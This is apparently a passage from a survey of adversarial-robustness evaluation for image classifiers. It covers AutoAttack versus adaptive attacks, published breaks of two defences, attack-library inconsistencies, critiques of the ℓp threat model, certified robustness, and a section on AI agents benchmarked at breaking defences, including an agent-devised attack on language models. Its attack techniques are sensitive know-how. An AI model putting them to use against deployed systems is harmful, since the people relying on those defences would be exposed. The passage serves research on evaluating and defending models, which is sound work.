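AutoAttack cannot be run directly on a defence with a detector, because it searches only for pictures that get a wrong label, and the attack still fails if the detector rejects the picture. AutoAttack's designers had tested it on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined. Even among those four, it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could evaluate a defence comprehensively.

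### The standardizers' reply

The thirteen breaks also count against adaptive evaluation as people practised it. Most of these developers had run what they regarded as adaptive attacks and had still overestimated their defences' robustness, in several cases by 50 points. A claim to have tried an adaptive attack meant very little unless readers knew who had tried and how hard. The AutoAttack paper had already made this complaint.

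Adaptive attacks are also a poor basis for ranking defences. If one expert reduces model A's accuracy to 30% and another reduces model B's to 40%, A may simply have faced the better attacker. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that the original evaluations fell short, and they stopped once they had, rather than measuring each defence as precisely as possible. Their figures of 15% for ME-Net without adversarial training and 11% for asymmetrical adversarial training therefore don't establish which defence is better.

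Speed is another drawback, since each adaptive attack begins with an expert reading a paper and its code.

RobustBench's maintainers limit their claim that AutoAttack is accurate to the models they admit. Some of the best support for this claim comes from researchers who favour adaptive attacks. When Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected defences for a benchmark in *AutoAdvExBench*, they left out most of the dozens of versions of adversarial training. They thought an attack on one version would very likely work on the others, since the differences matter for training but not for evaluation. If so, one well-tested attack can serve for all of them, and the RobustBench leaderboard consists largely of such models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues mainly for stronger adaptive attacks on language models, but acknowledges that simple algorithms such as PGD do far better than any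 human against image defences.

So the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. They still disagree about how far to trust a good AutoAttack score when a defence is new, and two prominent defences have tested that since 2020.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed this defence in 2024. It makes several copies of the picture at different resolutions, adds random noise to each, and feeds them all to one network. It then takes a prediction from several layers of the network as well as the last, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax:

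1. Within each layer, subtract the top class's score from every score, so that the favourite has a score of zero.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Give each class its third-highest score across the layers, and choose the class with the highest result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed their defence so that an attacker who fools one or two layers should not be able to decide the outcome. Using AutoAttack, they reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, which would have been a new route to robustness. They also had what looked like independent evidence. When they changed a blank image without limit to make the model classify it as a cat, the result had catlike features. Robust models often behave like this, so it suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

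Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model from the official code and added improvements to the attack one at a time:

| Attack, at a budget of 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, aimed at a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
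| The same, averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

They used only 100 pictures per dataset, but a sampling error of a few points cannot explain a drop of 50 points. They could not test the models behind the 72% figure because neither the models nor their training code was public. It would be surprising if those models did much better.

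RobustBench's rules would have excluded the defence for using random numbers, so in that sense they worked, and the case does not contradict its maintainers. But the randomness was only part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues held the noise fixed, the loss became much smoother but still had a dip that could trap an attack, and the largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax. CrossMax involves no randomness, no search and no zero gradients by design, so a version of this defence with fixed noise might well have satisfied the entry rules. These results do not show whether Square Attack would then have raised the warning flag.

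Zhang and colleagues could have spotted the trouble without inventing any attack, because they used a check that tests the attack instead of the defence. The check, devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, replaces the model's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. A sound attack should succeed every time, but the one used for this defence succeeded 60% of the time. The check should be used more widely because it is a standard procedure that anyone can repeat, yet it adapts to each defence.

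The attackers made a mistake of their own, which supports the standardizers' case. The first version of the report, by four of the seven authors, gave results from an attack that exceeded the 8/255 limit. Each stage of the attack measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the changes were up to ten times too large. Fort found the bug. Because nobody disputed the limit, everyone could agree that the first result was invalid. The corrected attack still broke the defence. The attackers now save their adversarial examples and check them with a separate program, which AutoAttack's users seldom need to do because so many people have already run the same code.

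The final paper combines that team's attack with a concurrent evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The second attack, based on Auto-PGD, left 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100, within about two and a half points of the first. This agreement is encouraging, but the teams had compared notes by then, so it is not a clean test of whether adaptive attackers reach similar results. Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, co-authored the final paper, which says that running AutoAttack off the shelf is not sufficient.

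### Diffusion purification

A defence called DiffPure had a longer career. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, add random noise to the incoming picture x and then have a diffusion model remove it:

noisy picture = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

Here α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller α means more noise. The model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked pictures closer together. Enough noise hides the attacker's changes, but too much also hides the cat, so the defender has to pick a level in between.

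The design makes gradients hard to compute, because tracing a pixel's effect through dozens of denoising steps requires storing every step, and the computer runs out of memory. Earlier purification defences had been tested with approximate gradients or with attacks that used none. Nie and colleagues thought this inadequate and used the adjoint method, which recomputes the steps backwards instead of storing them. They ran AutoAttack with these gradients, called the test adaptive, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On the same test, they claimed gains of up to 5.44 points over the best adversarial training.

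Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the adjoint method was giving attacks inaccurate gradients. The method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on a numerical solver whose errors can make the gradients wrong. Their attack removed the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, so the process fit in memory and they could calculate its gradient directly. Under PGD with gradients averaged over the randomness, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with direct ones. The accuracy of GDMP, a related defence, fell from 75.59% with the older stand-in gradient to 24.06% with the direct gradient.

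*DiffAttack* (2023) tested DiffPure with a new attack designed for purification, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested it using PGD with gradients computed through the whole purification process.

| Measured by | Attack | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, gradients of a shorter process | 63.60% |
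| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | PGD, full gradients | 55.96% |
| *DiffAttack* | Attack designed for purification | 46.88% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, gradients of a shorter process | 46.84% |

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another estimate, 45.83%. When DiffPure appeared, adversarial training was scoring about 65% under AutoAttack. DiffPure initially scored higher than that, but any of the last three rows in the table would put it well behind. A leaderboard would also struggle with adaptive results, because competent people attacked the same defence at the same budget and got results nine points apart.

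Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a successful attack on a model whose answers to the same picture vary at random. Most of these studies built an adversarial example and ran it through the purifier once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that this understates the risk, since an attacker can often submit the same picture again. Suppose each adversarial example gets through on 20% of tries. Testing each one once would give a robustness of about 80%. An attacker allowed ten tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but for different threat models, and Nie and colleagues had not said how many tries the attacker gets.

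In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found errors in every earlier program for computing exact gradients through these defences. One was a rounding problem that made the program use slightly different time steps going forwards and backwards, and another was averaging over too few random samples. After they fixed the errors and allowed repeated tries, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. They also report robust accuracy of about 0% under an attack that spreads smooth changes over many pixels, but they contrast it with norm-limited attacks, so that figure should not be read as accuracy at 8/255.

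Kassis and colleagues found that, with correct gradients, AutoAttack did significantly better than earlier work had suggested, even when they tested each adversarial example only once. The extra techniques that others had invented for attacking purification made attacks less effective. This conflicts with Lee and Kim, who found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD. The most likely explanation is that Kassis and colleagues gave AutoAttack better gradients and averaged over up to 128 random samples, while Lee and Kim used 20 for PGD. The attack was therefore no longer off the shelf, since someone had to understand the defence well enough to compute its gradient correctly, but after that a standard search was enough.

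RobustBench's ban on randomness would have kept DiffPure out too, but Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves and compared the result with those of adversarially trained models. Excluding a defence from a leaderboard doesn't prevent people from using the leaderboard's test where it is unreliable, and a reader who sees two AutoAttack scores side by side will naturally assume they are comparable.

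### One attack, two libraries

Even when an attack is fixed, its strength depends on the program that runs it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, a system for comparing attacks, and uses it to test 102 of them on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. AttackBench allows every attack the same number of passes through the network, counting both forward and backward passes, and keeps the best adversarial example the attack finds.

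For each network, AttackBench plots the accuracy under an attack at every budget, alongside the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks achieved at that budget. The smaller the area between the two curves, the higher the attack's "optimality", which AttackBench averages over the networks. Optimality runs from 0 to 1, and an attack that always matched the best result would score 1.

Auto-PGD, the core of AutoAttack, was one of the four best attacks overall. On CIFAR-10, its version in the AdvLib software library scored 90.9%, while the version in another library, ART, scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found versions of attacks that crashed or mixed up the class labels.

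A developer who reports a test with "Auto-PGD" may therefore have run a strong attack or a weak one. This is a good reason to have one group run the same program on everybody's model, as RobustBench does. Adaptive attacks can also be weak without anyone noticing, because researchers write much of the code from scratch each time and have nobody else's results to check it against.

AttackBench cannot show whether its best attacks are good enough. It scores each attack against the best of the attacks it tested, so if they all missed the same adversarial examples, their scores would not drop. It also covers only gradient-based attacks.

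### Can AI agents do the adapting?

Adaptive evaluation would change a lot if a program could read a new defence's code and design an attack on it. AutoAdvExBench measures how well AI agents do this. Carlini and colleagues started from 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code, and tried to run each one. Most still did not run after a few hours of work. They kept 51 implementations from 46 papers and added 24 tidier ones from a Google self-study course.

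An agent gets a defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may change each one, and must return altered pictures within that limit. The task suits automation because the result is easy to check. The agent counts as having broken the defence if accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack.

In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on real research code used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form, computed gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and broke 11, or 21%. Running the model cost between 51 cents and $3.74 per defence, depending on which model was used. Four months later, in the version presented at ICML, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences in real research code and that several agents combined broke 37%. The combined agents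 broke 87% of the self-study defences.

Much of the difficulty was ordinary software trouble. In the March tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. More important here, the best agent never found the fix when a defence had masked gradients that pointed the wrong way. Its successes came mostly from getting the code to run and then applying a standard attack, which suggests that many published defences can be broken with little adaptation.

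These figures are well over a year old, and newer agents would almost certainly do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods. The paper proposes that any new defence should withstand at least attacks of this kind. The agents had a clear score to improve, as they would when attacking an image defence.

An agent could answer the standardizers' main complaints, because anyone could run the same agent, with the same instructions and spending limit, on every defence. At 2025 prices, attacking all 75 defences in the benchmark cost about $38 to $280 in model fees, so the maintainers of a leaderboard could afford to repeat the attacks whenever a better agent came out. They would have to, because scores from different agents would not be comparable. They would also need to run each agent several times, since it may not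 find the decisive idea on every run.

The threshold would need to change too. Halving a model's accuracy is enough to show a defence is bad, but the leading models on RobustBench differ by a few points or less. Carlini and colleagues also warn that their copies of some defences may be simplified or badly tuned, so a successful attack on a copy in the benchmark does not prove the original is broken.

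### What would settle it

Ensemble everything everywhere and DiffPure show that AutoAttack can be wrong by 25 points or more on designs the leaderboard excludes, but they do not test the leaderboard maintainers' claim about the designs it admits. The leaderboard's column for the best reported attack provides evidence about that claim. Outsiders contribute to it voluntarily, though, so a model with no outside entry may be robust, or nobody may have tried to attack it.

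A fair test would start with a random sample of admitted models that carry no warning flag. It would also need extra models with unfamiliar designs, because a sample of only adversarially trained networks would favour the standardizers. At least two teams, or several agents, would attack each model for the same length of time without seeing each other's work. A separate program would check every adversarial example against the published budget.

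If the best adaptive attack almost never beat AutoAttack by more than a point, developers of such models could reasonably test with AutoAttack alone. If it beat AutoAttack by ten points on even a few of the unfamiliar designs, nobody should trust a high score for a new idea until an adaptive attack had been tried on it. If the teams' results differed by ten points on the same model, researchers could still use adaptive attacks to refute claims, but should not use them to rank defences.

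## The case that the agreed rules measure the wrong thing

Even a perfect comparison of attacks would show only how well a model resists the changes its threat model allows, not whether anyone would attack a real system that way. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued that most defence papers had settled on a game with no link to any specific security problem. They accepted that measurable rules had made follow-up research easy, but objected that so many of the papers presented the game as security work.

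### The standard rules and five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues found much the same rules, often unstated, in well over fifty recent papers. The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may change it only within an ℓp ball around the original, and usually wins if the model gives any wrong label.

They compared these rules with five kinds of attacker, who differ in what they are free to submit.

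| Kind of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given picture, altered so that nobody could tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given picture, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
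| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who stream boxing matches illegally don't care whether the copy looks like the original. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it because they want to see the fight. Spammers often build an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

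The standard rules come closest to the first row of the table, but they don't fit it well either. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most photographs it is a large change in any ℓp distance. A budget big enough to allow the shift would also allow changes that anyone could see.

### Why real attackers don't need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes indistinguishable from the original input, and found none. A subtle change may be easier to deny or may escape detection for longer, but an attacker who can't manage one can still make a visible change.

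The most common example in the defence papers was a stop sign, altered very slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction has no reason to keep the change small. He can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works from every angle and in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs even if nobody attacks them. A classifier that resists tiny perturbations but misreads unaltered signs more often could easily make the car less safe.

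Another paper had suggested that drivers might alter their licence plates to fool traffic cameras. The attacker does have some reason to keep the plate looking normal, since police who stop him for something else may notice it. But people can review the camera's photographs, and a driver who receives someone else's ticket can challenge it in court, so an adversarial plate that a human can still read would fail. A spray that overexposes the photograph, or some fake mud, would defeat both the camera and the reviewer.

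Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches and accept that someone may yet find a realistic case for the standard rules. Their failure to find one is weaker evidence than a survey of actual attacks would be. Still, the researchers who wrote more than fifty papers had every reason to supply a good example, and the ones they gave are unconvincing after a few minutes' thought about what the attacker wants.

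### Attacking without changing anything

Gilmer and colleagues also propose a simple test of whether a set of rules makes sense, called the test-set attack. The attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed is vulnerable, because each makes some mistakes on its test set. Many defences make more mistakes than an undefended model, so they are easier to attack this way.

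The problem has shrunk since 2018 but not disappeared. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that tops the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. Somebody submitting random test pictures would find a mistake about once in every 16 tries. The best undefended classifiers are close to 100% accurate, so finding a mistake would take many more tries.

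Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with his colleagues about this, and Gilmer and colleagues printed his dissent in the paper. He thinks the number of errors is usually the wrong thing to count in security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step of fixed size in a direction computed from the gradient. It produces one altered image for each original, so the images it can reach fill no volume in the space of possible images. Yet most undefended models misclassify nearly all of them, and anybody can compute them.

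Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a defence costs *a* points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains *b* points on attacked ones. If a share *p* of the inputs comes from attackers, the defence is worth having when

p × b > (1 − p) × a, or p > a / (a + b)

For adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 defence tested on ImageNet, the break-even share was 7.1%. The gain under attack was therefore about 13 times the loss on ordinary pictures. A form of adversarial training in the same comparison was not the best choice at any value of *p*. In his keynote that year, Goodfellow also warned that a better attack could shrink *b* and so raise the break-even share.

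Goodfellow has the stronger argument about how to compare errors, because a mistake that an attacker can produce on demand is worse than one found only by chance. But he also notes in the keynote that an attacker who finds a single mistake can submit it repeatedly, so even a rare error can be exploited reliably. Neither side's reasoning supports judging a model's security by its robust accuracy alone.

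### Scribbling on the background

Gilmer and colleagues used the digit classifier from Mądry's group to show how much the ball leaves out. They imagined an attacker who wants to get an abusive picture of a particular person past a social media filter and can alter the picture however he likes, as long as the person remains recognisable. In their experiment, the digit stands in for the person.

They defined the background as every pixel more than two steps from a bright part of the digit, and let the attacker change those pixels in any way. The digit itself stayed untouched, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

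A second attack drew a line at a random angle across the picture. It used no gradients and required no knowledge of the model or its training data. Half the time, it found an error within six queries.

Neither attack counts as a break, for the same reason that Sharma and Chen's did not, and Gilmer and colleagues themselves call the first result unsurprising. But they conclude from the distances that a ball large enough to contain the altered images would also contain images of other digits. Researchers could keep raising robust accuracy within the agreed ball without making any progress against someone who draws on the image with a marker pen.

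The line attack results call for a little more caution than the background attack results, because a stroke at a random angle could turn some 1s into passable 4s or 7s, and Gilmer and colleagues give no figures on how well people read the altered digits. Such changes can't explain a median of six queries, though, since most digits with a line through them are still easy to read.

Gilmer and colleagues propose starting with a real system and the attacks that people already make on it. They praise an early spam filter whose designers noticed that spammers misspelled telltale words and built it to handle the misspellings. Where no attacks have been recorded, they suggest testing models on families of harmless changes that the developers did not use in training. Scores on these tests are easy to measure because they require no search for the worst case, but they are less informative about a determined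 attacker, who will search for it. The researchers concede that random changes usually disturb a model less than adversarial ones do.

### When the picture really has changed

The objections so far concern attacks outside the ball of allowed changes. There is also a problem inside it, because the method assumes that no allowed change alters what a picture shows. If that is false, the score is wrong even as a measure of robustness to the allowed changes.

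Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate this with a deliberately crude classifier for handwritten digits that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most digits consist almost entirely of very dark and very bright pixels, so an attacker can change each pixel by nearly 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale without affecting what the network receives. By the usual measure, the classifier is very robust. But an attacker can also fade parts of a 4 and brighten other pixels until people read a different digit, without changing the rounded image or the classifier's answer.

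Jacobsen and colleagues call such images invariance-based adversarial examples. The image's true class changes but the model's prediction doesn't, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. To make these images automatically, they took a digit and searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then moved each pixel of the original towards the other digit, as far as the budget permitted, and asked 40 people to label the results.

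*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the study. The same five researchers added a larger budget and 50 digits that one of them had altered by hand in an image editor.

| Largest change per pixel | How the images were made | Images to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatically | 21% |
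| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatically | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The 21% figure seems to count whichever label most people chose. Jacobsen and colleagues report that at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for only 14 of the 100 images. So at the budget Mądry's group used, attempts to change an image's true class usually fail.

The closest pair of different digits that Goodfellow found was 0.76 apart in ℓ∞ distance. The image halfway between them is 0.38 from each, which is within a budget of 0.4. To be robust on both digits at that budget, a model would have to give that image two different labels.

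Other researchers had published a model with a proof of at least 87% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their 100 automatically altered images for that budget. It gave the original label on 96% of them, consistent with the proof, but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. It agreed with the labellers on 12% of the images altered by hand. Tramèr and colleagues describe the defence as broken, even though they consider the proof mathematically correct.

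Tramèr and colleagues also argue that training for robustness makes this kind of failure more common. Among the images at a budget of 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label to 33%, and the adversarially trained model from Mądry's group gave it to none. That comparison rests on about 21 images, and in the 2019 version of the study the undefended network also scored zero. Better evidence comes from a series of models they trained with steadily larger budgets. The larger the budget, the less often the model's label changed when the digit did.

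Handwritten digits are unusual because researchers can make models robust to very large changes in them. Most work on colour pictures allows much smaller changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10, but that is three times the standard limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether images altered within the standard limit could still be recognised. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions of these images. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 of the 2,629 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, often because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class.

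Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The team also estimates that people would score about 90% on the full set of attacked images, so a perfect score may be impossible.

These figures are rough. The study used few labellers, and they knew what it was about. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, so some of the 727 were probably bad photographs. The 90% assumes that people would correctly label every attacked picture that the model got right, and nobody had designed the attacks to fool people. But even if half of the 727 were valid, the standard score would still count hundreds of reasonable answers as errors.

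If the perturbation ball is too large, an attack can turn a horse into something that looks like a deer while the label stays "horse". The model is then marked wrong for answering "deer" and right for answering "horse", so its score can be too low or too high.

A better measure of distance would help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification problem it was supposed to help test. A perfect measure would always place a picture nearer to every picture of its own class than to any picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues observe that anyone who had such a measure could correctly classify any new picture by giving it the label of the nearest known example.

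### What the ball is for

Goodfellow, who helped to introduce the ball, sees it as a way to label altered pictures without paying people to do it. Scoring a classifier on a picture outside the dataset requires knowing the right answer, and having people label every attacked image is slow and expensive. With the ball, each altered picture gets the label of the nearby original. Much of the criticism assumes that the ball is meant to describe changes people can't see, which Goodfellow calls a common misconception. On his view, ε should be as large as it can be without changing the class, whether or not people notice the changes.

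Goodfellow describes the result as a toy game and compares it to the fruit fly in biology, which researchers study because it is convenient. He had hoped some simple idea would win the game and also work on inputs that are hard to label. By 2018 he called the outcome disappointing. The best defences had come from training directly on the score, and they did not carry over to attacks outside the ball.

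Carlini and colleagues offer a stronger defence of the ℓp ball. They admit that ℓp limits don't match real threats and that robustness within them guarantees nothing beyond them. But they think a model that can't withstand small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules, so the restricted problem is worth solving first.

This argument is sound when the real attacker can do everything the rules allow and more. Somebody uploading a picture to a website controls every pixel. If a change of 8/255 is enough to fool the model, he can make that change, even though he could also crop the picture or scribble on it. The argument is weaker for an attacker who has to work through a camera. He can't set individual pixels, so he may have no way to produce the model's worst errors inside the ball.

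### Why certificates need a ball

Mangal, Leino and colleagues give the fullest defence of the convention in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). They first admit that the practical impact of this research is unclear, since companies deploy models that adversarial examples can fool and few use certified defences. They then argue that ℓp robustness is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, and that proofs are the way to end the contest between attackers and defenders.

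A proof that no allowed change alters the model's answer needs an exact definition of "allowed". The ball provides one, and it makes some proofs very short. Suppose the model's top score leads the runner-up by m, and this lead can't shrink by more than K for each unit of distance. Then no change smaller than

m / K

can alter the answer. With a lead of 0.6 and a K of 2, the picture is safe up to a distance of 0.3. Developers can build a network so that K is known in advance, and checking a picture then takes hardly any time.

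Nobody can write a similar proof for "every picture that still looks like a cat", because there is no formula for looking like a cat. A second neural network could judge the resemblance, but Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the proof worthless. They add that the ball is useful beyond pixels. For instance, researchers can certify a model against rotation by putting the limit on the angle.

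The lower bound that certificates put on robust accuracy depends on two conditions, which Mangal and colleagues state in a theorem. Natural pictures of different classes must be at least 2ε apart, and the true class must stay the same throughout the ball around each one. They call these assumptions mild and suggest that the first makes the second feasible. But the second can fail even when the first holds. At a budget of 0.3, the closest pair of differently labelled digits, leaving out the 1s, is well over 0.6 apart, yet people still relabelled some of the altered images. Measuring the distances between natural pictures could not have revealed this problem, because the relabelled images were not natural pictures.

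Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate doesn't guarantee that the model's answer is right, so a classifier that calls everything a cat would get a certificate on every picture.

An adversarial example can have a certificate too. Suppose an attacker moves a picture of a cat by a distance of 0.8, to a point where the model answers "dog" and would still answer "dog" after any further change of up to 0.5. A system that relies on certified answers will accept it. Another theorem from Mangal and colleagues states that no input with a certificate is an adversarial example, but it assumes that the attacker moved the picture by no more than the certified distance, which here is 0.5. Both papers are right about the mathematics but disagree about whether a person running a real system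 could ever know that this assumption holds.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that a certificate in one norm may cover very little in another. Mangal and colleagues measure the field's progress at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level, the smallest step a normal image file can record, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 0.22. A certificate for 0.14 therefore doesn't rule out an attack that makes this change.

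They accept the reply that partial protection is better than none, but they worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will stop taking other precautions. They offer no evidence that anyone has, though so few certified models are in use that there would be little to find. Their objection is therefore to how researchers advertise certificates. The proofs work as Mangal and colleagues describe against an attacker who keeps to the limit.

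### Which objections could rescue a broken defence?

Complaining that the rules are unrealistic does little to help an author whose defence has just been broken, because the author chose the limit and the attacker kept to it. If no real attacker would respect an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, both the break and the defence matter less. The stop sign, the test-set attack and the scribbled background bear on whether a result is important. They refute a paper only if it claimed more than its threat model covered, for example that its defence made self-driving cars secure.

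The objection about changed pictures is different, because it can invalidate individual adversarial examples. A defender can fairly say that an image the attacker still labels "horse" now shows a deer. On CIFAR-10 this could account for roughly seven points of accuracy, going by the 727 images out of 10,000. That could affect the order of the top models on the leaderboard, but it can't explain collapses to near zero, such as that of k-winners-take-all. Correcting for it would require checking the images separately for each model, because an attack produces different images for each one.

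For certified defences the same objection works against the defender. The proof for the digit model at 0.4 shows that no attack within the limit can change its answer on 87% of the test digits. It doesn't show that the answer is right for the altered digit, and anyone who reads "87% robust accuracy" will think it does. Stating the budget in advance did not prevent this, because the budget was too large. The model's developers could have found this out by having a few people alter some digits by hand within the limit and asking others to read them. The automatic method, which turned only 37% of the digits into something else, would have made the budget look much safer than it was.

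## What the conventions entrenched

A badly chosen limit does more harm when everybody uses it. Mądry's group allowed changes of up to 8/255 in its 2017 CIFAR-10 challenge, and RobustBench adopted the same figure in 2020 and still uses it to rank models. Critics charge that this measurable problem crowded out better ones. They object to four choices that researchers could have changed separately: the ℓp ball, the single budget, the handful of image datasets, and the kinds of model that compete. The evidence against some of these choices is much stronger than against others.

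### Where the entries went

In 2021 Croce and colleagues published the number of entries in each RobustBench ranking. Besides the ℓp rankings, the site has one for common corruptions such as blur and noise, which involve no attacker.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63 | 18 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14 | none | 4 |
| ImageNet | 6 | none | 7 |

Half of the 127 entries were in a single ranking, and three quarters used CIFAR-10.

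RobustBench can't have caused much of this, because it was about a year old and its maintainers had taken most of the models from published papers. They chose ℓ∞ and ℓ2 because those were already the most studied settings. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which appeared three months before the leaderboard, describes a "standard" threat model in which researchers call a network robust if it classifies a certain share of altered test pictures correctly. The paper adds that it remains unclear how this applies to vision systems in use.

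The RobustBench leaderboard seems to have preserved the pattern. In 2021 its maintainers listed possible new rankings for changes to a few pixels, adversarial patches, several norms at once and attacks unseen in training. In June 2025 its front page still described only ℓ∞, ℓ2 and common corruptions. In 2026 Scionis, Melis and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the available benchmarks did not cover sparse changes, which alter a few pixels heavily.

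Security researchers had narrowed their attention too. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading computer security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% focused on computer vision, 89% tested only neural networks and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks. The figures end in 2021, when RobustBench was just getting started, so they describe the field it entered. They don't show how many papers used an ℓp ball.

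### What attackers and companies do

Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) also looked for real attacks of the kind the benchmarks simulate. In the conference talk on their paper, they said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which were sent to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that were decades old.

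A really good attack would not show up in this evidence. A phishing page that the detector confidently classified as harmless would never have entered the queue of uncertain cases, and a victim who doesn't notice an attack can't report it to a database. The speakers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

They also described a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the query count leaves out human effort, which may be a greater burden on attackers than the queries. Only three of the 88 papers gave any cost in dollars.

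Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build AI systems about what an outsider can access. The conditions for a white-box attack, access to both the model and its inputs, held for 4.1% of the respondents' systems, and black-box conditions held for 34.6%. The paper also compares the number of queries outsiders can make with the minimum that eleven published black-box attacks need.

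| Queries | Attacks needing this many | Systems allowing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | not applicable | 15.6% |

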